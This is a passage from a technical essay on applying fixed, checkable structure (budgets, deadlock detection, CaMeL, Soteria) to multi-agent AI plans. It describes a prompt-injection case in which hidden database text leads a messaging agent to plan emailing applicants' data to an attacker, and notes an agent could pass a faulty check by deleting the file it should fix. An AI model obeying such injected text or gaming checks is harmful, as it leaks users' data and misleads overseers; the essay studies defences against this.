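Recent results strengthen this objection. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix kernel. It has 6,657 lines, runs on several cores, and includes preemption inside the kernel, two kinds of lock, and flags in shared memory that tasks use without any lock. Ravenscar was never meant to allow most of this. The agents and the two researchers took 102 days, including the time to develop the underlying method, produced about 1.6 million lines of proof, and found 11 bugs in the kernel. The researchers planned the proof and designed its intermediate layers, and their prompts were about three times as long as their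 paper.

Agents can also work with less help. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the lemmas of Iris, a logic for reasoning about concurrent programs. With up to 30 attempts at each, it proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules and 217 about parts of Rust's standard library, such as its locks. The proof checker accepted or rejected every attempt, and other checks blocked proofs that assumed what they were supposed to prove. However, human experts had already chosen and stated the lemmas, which is a large part of the work of verifying a new program.

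*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an acceptance check for AI-written code. Its agents use the proof language Lean to try to prove that a program for a graphics processor has no data races and computes the same function as a short reference program. If they fail, the system rejects the program. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the proofs for all five of the harder programs, using an average of 107 million input tokens per program.

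Their results also provide the best reply to the objection. GLM 5.3, a weaker model, proved only one of the same five programs. Of the 12 easier programs, in the language closest to the hardware, it proved 10, while two other models proved three each. Zhang and colleagues attribute every failure to a proof that ran out of attempts or money. A rejection therefore does not show that the program is wrong, and a stronger model or a larger budget may reverse it. Checking Ravenscar's rules and calculating response times do not require a search for a proof. The same code and inputs always give the same result, and a rejection identifies a statement or task that the AI can change.

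*AccelSync* shows how much checking time a restricted structure can save. The programs it covers have a fixed number of stages that communicate through queues of fixed size, and they never create threads. These rules resemble Ravenscar's, and they let the checker examine a typical production program in 7.6 milliseconds. An and colleagues also gave CBMC, a general-purpose model checker, a very small program of this kind for another chip, and CBMC reached its two-minute limit without finishing. However, fixed checks repeat the same mistakes every time. The first version of the checker for that other chip raised 10 false alarms in a library of 83 programs before its developers corrected it.

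The contrast is less sharp for a complete SPARK gatekeeper. Flow analysis needs no search, and comparing two priorities is trivial, but GNATprove has to search for proofs that the sequential code never overflows or divides by zero. In AdaCore's trial, some proofs succeeded only with more prover time or extra assertions. The result of such a check can therefore depend on the time limit, although the gatekeeper can fix that limit in advance. The cost may still be modest. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, written by an AdaCore manager, reports that AI-assisted proof sessions spend most of their time running the prover, which is much cheaper than running a large model.

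Deadlines are a stronger reason to keep the restrictions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich prove that xv6 never produces a wrong output, but they leave to later work the proof that it eventually produces any output. Zhang and colleagues prove that each program finishes within a stated number of steps, but not within a stated time. An AI might one day prove response times for programs with requeues and changing numbers of tasks, but it would still need a bound on every queue and on the number of tasks. Ravenscar supplies those bounds without a proof. On computers without an operating system, such programs would also need a larger run-time system, because GNAT typically offers only Ravenscar and Jorvik there, according to AdaCore's *Concurrency and Real-Time*.

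Tools that search for proofs also depend on restrictions. Zhang and colleagues refuse programs that use atomic operations. They also require work to proceed in phases, and within a phase no two threads may touch the same data if either writes to it. They rejected a published program for a race that could not affect its result. *SentryWard* (2026), a verifier for programs on graphics processors, could not handle 17 of 189 cases, all with control flow that changes at run time. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), a developer of the older verifier GPUVerify explains that the team checked only for data races so that the tool could work automatically. Even then, its theorem provers remained fragile.

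The effort needed to prove code correct matters less when the code rarely changes. Months of work on a kernel or run-time system can be worthwhile because many programs rely on it, and anyone can recheck the finished proof without having to find it again. That effort is harder to justify for application code that an AI rewrites every day. Engineers could therefore use AI-written proofs for the run-time system and keep the fixed checks for the programs that run on it. The proven run-time system could perhaps support a timed entry call, which neither profile now allows.

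## Fixed structure for multi-step programs written by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as software functions that search the web, read a database or send an email. A multi-step program here means a plan in which agents call tools and other agents. For example, one agent might search for sources, another write a summary of them and a third check the summary.

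Many agents have no fixed plan. At each step, the model reads everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) found this design in 42 of 70 open-source agent projects. The design sets no limit on retries, and the model can change its plan without leaving a record of the old one. How long the program can run depends on choices made during the run, so an engineer who needs to know has the same problem as with full Ada.

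### Ravenscar's rules applied to a plan

Several of Ravenscar's ideas have a direct counterpart in a plan for agents:

| Under Ravenscar | In a plan for agents | What an engineer can work out in advance |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks exist from the start | The plan lists every agent, and no agent can start another | The number of agents |
| Tasks wait only for set times, entries and suspension objects | Agents wait only at points written in the plan, each for a named agent or tool | Which agents can wait for which |
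| At most one task waits on an entry | Each message queue has a maximum length | The largest backlog of messages |
| Each task has a worst-case execution time | Each agent has a budget, which limits its calls and the time per call | The longest possible run |

A separate program has to enforce these rules, because a model may ignore instructions in its prompt.

Ceiling locking has no counterpart for agents, because they usually run at the same time on remote computers. Like tasks on different processor cores, agents can deadlock over shared resources unless they all acquire the resources in the same order.

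Wei's design, Graph Harness, restricts programs to make them easier to analyze, much as Ravenscar does. It turns a plan into a fixed graph of steps with no cycles. The planner can replace the graph with a new version only after retries and a local repair have failed. Steps cannot expand into further graphs during the run, and the program cannot try two fixes at once and cancel the slower one. These restrictions let engineers check the dependencies between steps and limit the retries. Wei has not implemented the design, so its benefits remain untested.

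### A 30-minute limit for three agents

Suppose the agents `Searcher`, `Writer` and `Checker` may each make at most ten calls to a model or tool, including failed calls, and a supervising program cuts off every call after 60 seconds. The agents can make at most 3 × 10 = 30 calls, so even if only one call runs at a time, they finish or stop within 30 × 60 seconds = 30 minutes.

This calculation ignores the short gaps between calls. It also assumes that the supervisor stops the program if all three agents are waiting for one another, because no call would be running and so no budget would run out. Waiting for a person's approval would need its own time limit.

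Now suppose that each agent may start two more. One agent starts two, those start four, and the tenth generation has 1,024 agents. The total is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047.

With ten calls each, they could make 20,470 calls, which would take about 14 days if run one at a time. Without a limit on generations, the number of calls would have no bound. A designer who needs helpers can declare a fixed pool of them, like the aircraft trackers in the Ravenscar example.

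A system can prevent deadlock without fixing the number of agents. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a system in which agents can create others during the run. An agent that calls another sleeps until it gets a reply. Calling a sleeping agent wakes it and cancels whatever it was waiting for, so a circle of waiting agents can never form. The ban on new agents is therefore mainly useful for limiting time and cost.

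The bound also grows if `Checker` can reject the summary and send the work back, because each rejection gives each of the three agents ten new calls. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that such a program still ends if, among other conditions, the whole plan shares one limit on how often work can go back. If that limit is R, the worst-case number of attempts is R + 1 times the number without rework. With R = 2, the three agents can make 90 calls in 90 minutes. Separate limits for each agent are not enough, because two agents could keep sending work back to each other and renewing each other's budgets.

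A declared limit is useful only if the program enforces it. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six limits in their own work that they had declared but never enforced. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a tool that looks for similar gaps by finding cycles in the graph of an agent program's possible steps and reporting those that no effective limit covers.

### Finding a circle of waiting agents before the run

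Suppose the plan for the three agents begins like this:

```
Searcher: wait for gaps from Checker,     then send sources to Writer
Writer:   wait for sources from Searcher, then send a draft to Checker
Checker:  wait for a draft from Writer,   then send gaps to Searcher
```

A checking program can draw an arrow from each agent to the one it waits for. Here the arrows form a circle from `Searcher` to `Checker` to `Writer` and back to `Searcher`. All three agents start by waiting, so none can proceed. The program can find this from the plan, before any agent makes a call. As in Ada, a circle doesn't prove that the agents will get stuck, and this plan would work if `Searcher` sent a first set of sources before waiting.

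Limiting queue length gives programs another reason to wait. Suppose `Writer` and `Checker` send each other comments through queues that hold five each, and each must send six before reading any. Both get stuck on the sixth comment. They would have continued with unlimited queues, so the deadlock checker has to treat sending to a full queue as a possible wait.

*SyncPlan* (2026) looks for the same kind of circle during the run by checking at every time step which agents are waiting for which. If it finds one, a coordinating model makes a new plan, but the agents may already have taken actions that do not fit it.

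A suitable language can make such circles impossible to write. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026), a single text describes the whole workflow, and each message is one statement that names its sender and receiver. One of the three messages has to come first in the text, so the circle above cannot occur. A translator then derives a separate program for each agent.

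Branches need extra messages between agents. In one of the paper's examples, a planning agent decides whether a person should review its plan. Another agent collects the results. If it doesn't know whether to expect a critique, it might accept the final result too early and leave the workflow unable to finish. The translator therefore adds a message that tells the affected agents which branch the planner chose.

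Bollig and colleagues used the proof language Lean to verify that the translated programs never deadlock, whatever the models output. The guarantee also covers workflows that a model generates during the run, as long as they follow the workflow language's rules. But the workflow language allows unlimited loops and queues, so the proof does not establish a limit on time or memory.

### How often language-model agents deadlock

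*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests agents on the dining philosophers, a classic problem about shared resources. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at the same time, nobody can eat.

When five copies of a model acted at the same time without exchanging messages, the deadlock rate ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose their actions at random deadlocked in 13% of runs. The researchers then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

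| Condition | Deadlock rate |
|---|---|
| Five agents, no messages | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before each action | 0% |
| A rule in the prompt about which fork to take first | 0% |
| Ten agents, no messages | 10% |

Under the rule, even-numbered philosophers were supposed to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, which prevents a circle in which each waits for the next. With only 20 runs, the result is still consistent with a true deadlock rate of up to about 16%. Nothing enforced the rule, but a supervisor could guarantee the order by refusing any fork requested out of order.

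The benchmark defines deadlock more loosely than Ada programmers would. It counts any moment when every fork is taken and nobody can eat, even though an agent could still put its fork down. It also counts runs that reach the 30-step limit before everyone has eaten enough. When agents took turns, 60% of Claude Opus 4.5's runs counted as deadlocks, mainly because its agents chose to wait until the steps ran out. Newer models have since replaced all those tested and may coordinate better.

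### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

Fixed plans can also protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that an agent reads. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced a defense called CaMeL in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the untrusted data. It writes the plan as a Python program.
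2. An interpreter runs the plan and keeps track of where each value came from.
3. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, a second model extracts it. This model has no access to tools.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter can check the values against security policies and refuse the call.

A hidden instruction can therefore change a value or affect which branch the program takes, but it cannot add a tool call to the plan.

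CaMeL accepts only a restricted subset of Python. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the subset excludes arbitrary `while` loops and other features that would make a plan's structure hard to extract. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing the subset with a language designed for security. CaMeL's restrictions serve security rather than timing, but their effect is similar to that of Ravenscar's, because a program can list all of a plan's tool calls before running the plan.

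The usual test for CaMeL is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 goals for an attacker. The tasks take place in a simulated office, chat service, bank and travel agency. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the tools in each setting among two to four agents, added an orchestrator to direct them, and tested five models:

| Protection | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
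| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| CaMeL extended to messages between agents | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the attacks were not tailored to the model and stronger ones might have succeeded.

The attacks that got past the separate defenses exploited messages between agents. In one demonstration, the orchestrator's plan copied text from a database into its instructions to a messaging agent. The text contained a hidden request to email job applicants' data to an attacker. The messaging agent treated everything from the orchestrator as trusted and planned the extra email. Each agent followed its own fixed plan, but the system still did something the user had not requested. The extended version prevents this by sending instructions and data separately, but it covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each has one parent. Protecting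 agents that communicate in circles or through queues remains an open problem.

CaMeL also makes some tasks impossible. On a second benchmark, with 112 tasks about industrial equipment, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating instructions from data lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average.

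Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. Suppose a user asks for the total of an invoice, but the email contains only a link to the invoice. An ordinary agent would open the link, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already includes that step. Some plans also continued with the wrong data. For example, an agent that could not find data for the requested dates might return data for nearby dates, and the plan had no step to check the dates.

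### Checking a plan against written rules

CaMeL enforces its policies one tool call at a time. Suppose an agent that handles security alerts must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, and must close or escalate every ticket it opens. If the agent skips the approval, a check at each call can detect this only when the agent tries to disconnect the computer, after the earlier steps have run. The check cannot detect that a ticket will never be closed or escalated.

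CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check before the run. It turns the Python plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker to search every path. It could fully check 22 of the 28 policies used with CaMeL on AgentDojo. Some of the others depend on facts known only during the run, such as who can currently read a file. CaMeLoT also treats loops as able to repeat any number of times, so it sometimes blocks a safe plan.

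The researchers ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, with plans by Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. Both systems allowed 42 plans that worked and 22 that didn't do what the user wanted, and both blocked 17. They disagreed on the other 16. The 17 blocked plans were all attempts at legitimate tasks. Some might have been recoverable in normal use, because CaMeLoT can have the model repair a rejected plan, but the researchers had switched this off.

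A stricter approach requires the model to write its plan in a small language designed for checking. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), an automatic verifier tries to prove that every tool call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path obeys the written policies. For example, the verifier would reject a cancellation plan with one branch for bookings less than 24 hours old and another for bookings more than 24 hours old, because a booking exactly 24 hours old fits neither. The published conditions for not getting stuck allow endless loops, so a verified plan still needs a budget.

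Soteria was tested on 207 tasks. These are the success rates with Claude Opus 4.6, counting only tasks completed without breaking a rule:

| Tasks | Best alternative method | Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Online orders | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Long tasks with files and documents | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Here the fixed plan improved the success rate. When Soteria blocks a tool call, the agent can see from the plan which permitted steps remain, while with other methods it must work out what to do next on its own. But an unprotected agent completed 30.2% of the long tasks if violations are ignored, so the rules may have prevented some ways of finishing.

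No run broke a rule, but this required both the plan check and a monitor that checks each call during the run. Without the monitor, 12 violations remained in airline tests with GPT-5.4 mini. The monitor is needed because an agent can depart from its plan, and Soteria sometimes runs a plan that it has only partly verified. The result also depends on the rules, some of which He and colleagues corrected or added while examining the results.

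Simpler checks need only the graph of a workflow. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts this graph from programs written with four popular agent frameworks. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to routine emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends the replies. The tool reports the dead end and the path that leads to it. It checked a graph with 5,000 steps in about a tenth of a second.

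The tool found structural faults in 5 of 18 workflows, but Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and included faults on purpose, so the figure doesn't measure how common such faults are. If a framework adds agents during the run, the result no longer applies until the tool checks the new graph. The tool can also mislabel steps in the graph. In one framework, it recognizes human approval by looking for the word "human" in a step's name, so it labels an approval step without that word in its name as a model call.

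### Why a bounded plan can still cause harm

A 60-second time limit on a model call guarantees only that the supervisor stops waiting, whereas a worst-case execution time is a limit within which a task completes its work. The time a model needs depends on the length of its answer and the load on the provider's computers, among other things, so there is no useful upper bound to calculate. The three agents will stop within 30 minutes, but they may not have a summary. A plan with a hard deadline therefore needs a safe fallback that does not depend on the model.

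Cutting off a call also doesn't undo its effects. Suppose a payment goes through just before the timeout, but the confirmation would arrive just after it. The supervisor records a failure, the agent tries again, and the customer pays twice. Even without a timeout, a budget of ten calls allows ten payments. The effects of tools are often difficult or impossible to reverse, as He and colleagues note. Soteria's proofs assume that the tool descriptions are accurate. If a tool's result contradicts its description, Soteria stops the run, but the tool has already acted. A plan can wait for a person's approval before calling a tool to do something irreversible.

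The structural checks also do not cover what messages mean. `Checker` can approve a summary with an invented source while staying within its budget and following the plan exactly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents exchange ordinary language, whose meaning can drift from one message to the next without an obvious error at any step. *Lean4Agent* (2026) describes a system that can prove that each step's requirements follow from the results of earlier steps, but the proof assumes that the model carries out each step correctly.

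Automatic checks on the finished work can help, but they can also be faulty. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks in their own published software that could pass when what they were meant to examine was missing. An agent could pass such a check by deleting the file it was supposed to correct.

A bounded structure therefore limits how long a plan can run and wait, but it doesn't limit the harm the plan can do. For example, a plan with one agent, one call and no waiting can delete a company's customer records in two seconds.

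### Guaranteed safe AI and open-ended tasks

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a more ambitious approach that aims to limit harm directly. The methods it describes have three parts: a mathematical model of how an AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the model. The paper argues that above a certain level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence that their systems are safe.

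Soteria resembles a small version of this proposal. Its tool descriptions serve as the model of the world, its policies as the specification and its plan checker as the verifier. This is manageable for airline bookings, where a database records most of the relevant effects and the company has already written down its rules. Writing the rules for each group of tasks took a few hours. For an agent that runs a research project or negotiates a contract, describing all the possible effects or stating in advance which ones are acceptable would be much harder.

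*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that model checking becomes infeasible as plans get longer and use more kinds of action. None of the studies it covers applied model checking to realistic long tasks, such as software repairs that may take hundreds of actions. Counting calls and searching for circles still take little computation at that length, so engineers could limit how long a plan runs and waits even when it is too large for a full proof.

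Even these simple checks are hard to apply to open-ended tasks, because nobody can write the whole plan at the start. An agent could work in stages, each with a new fixed plan that is checked before the stage begins. Limiting the number of stages would bound the total time. With five stages, for example, the three agents would stop within two and a half hours, excluding the time to write and check the plans. But the planning model would have to read the results of one stage before planning the next. If those results included untrusted text, an attacker could influence the new plan, which CaMeL was designed to prevent.
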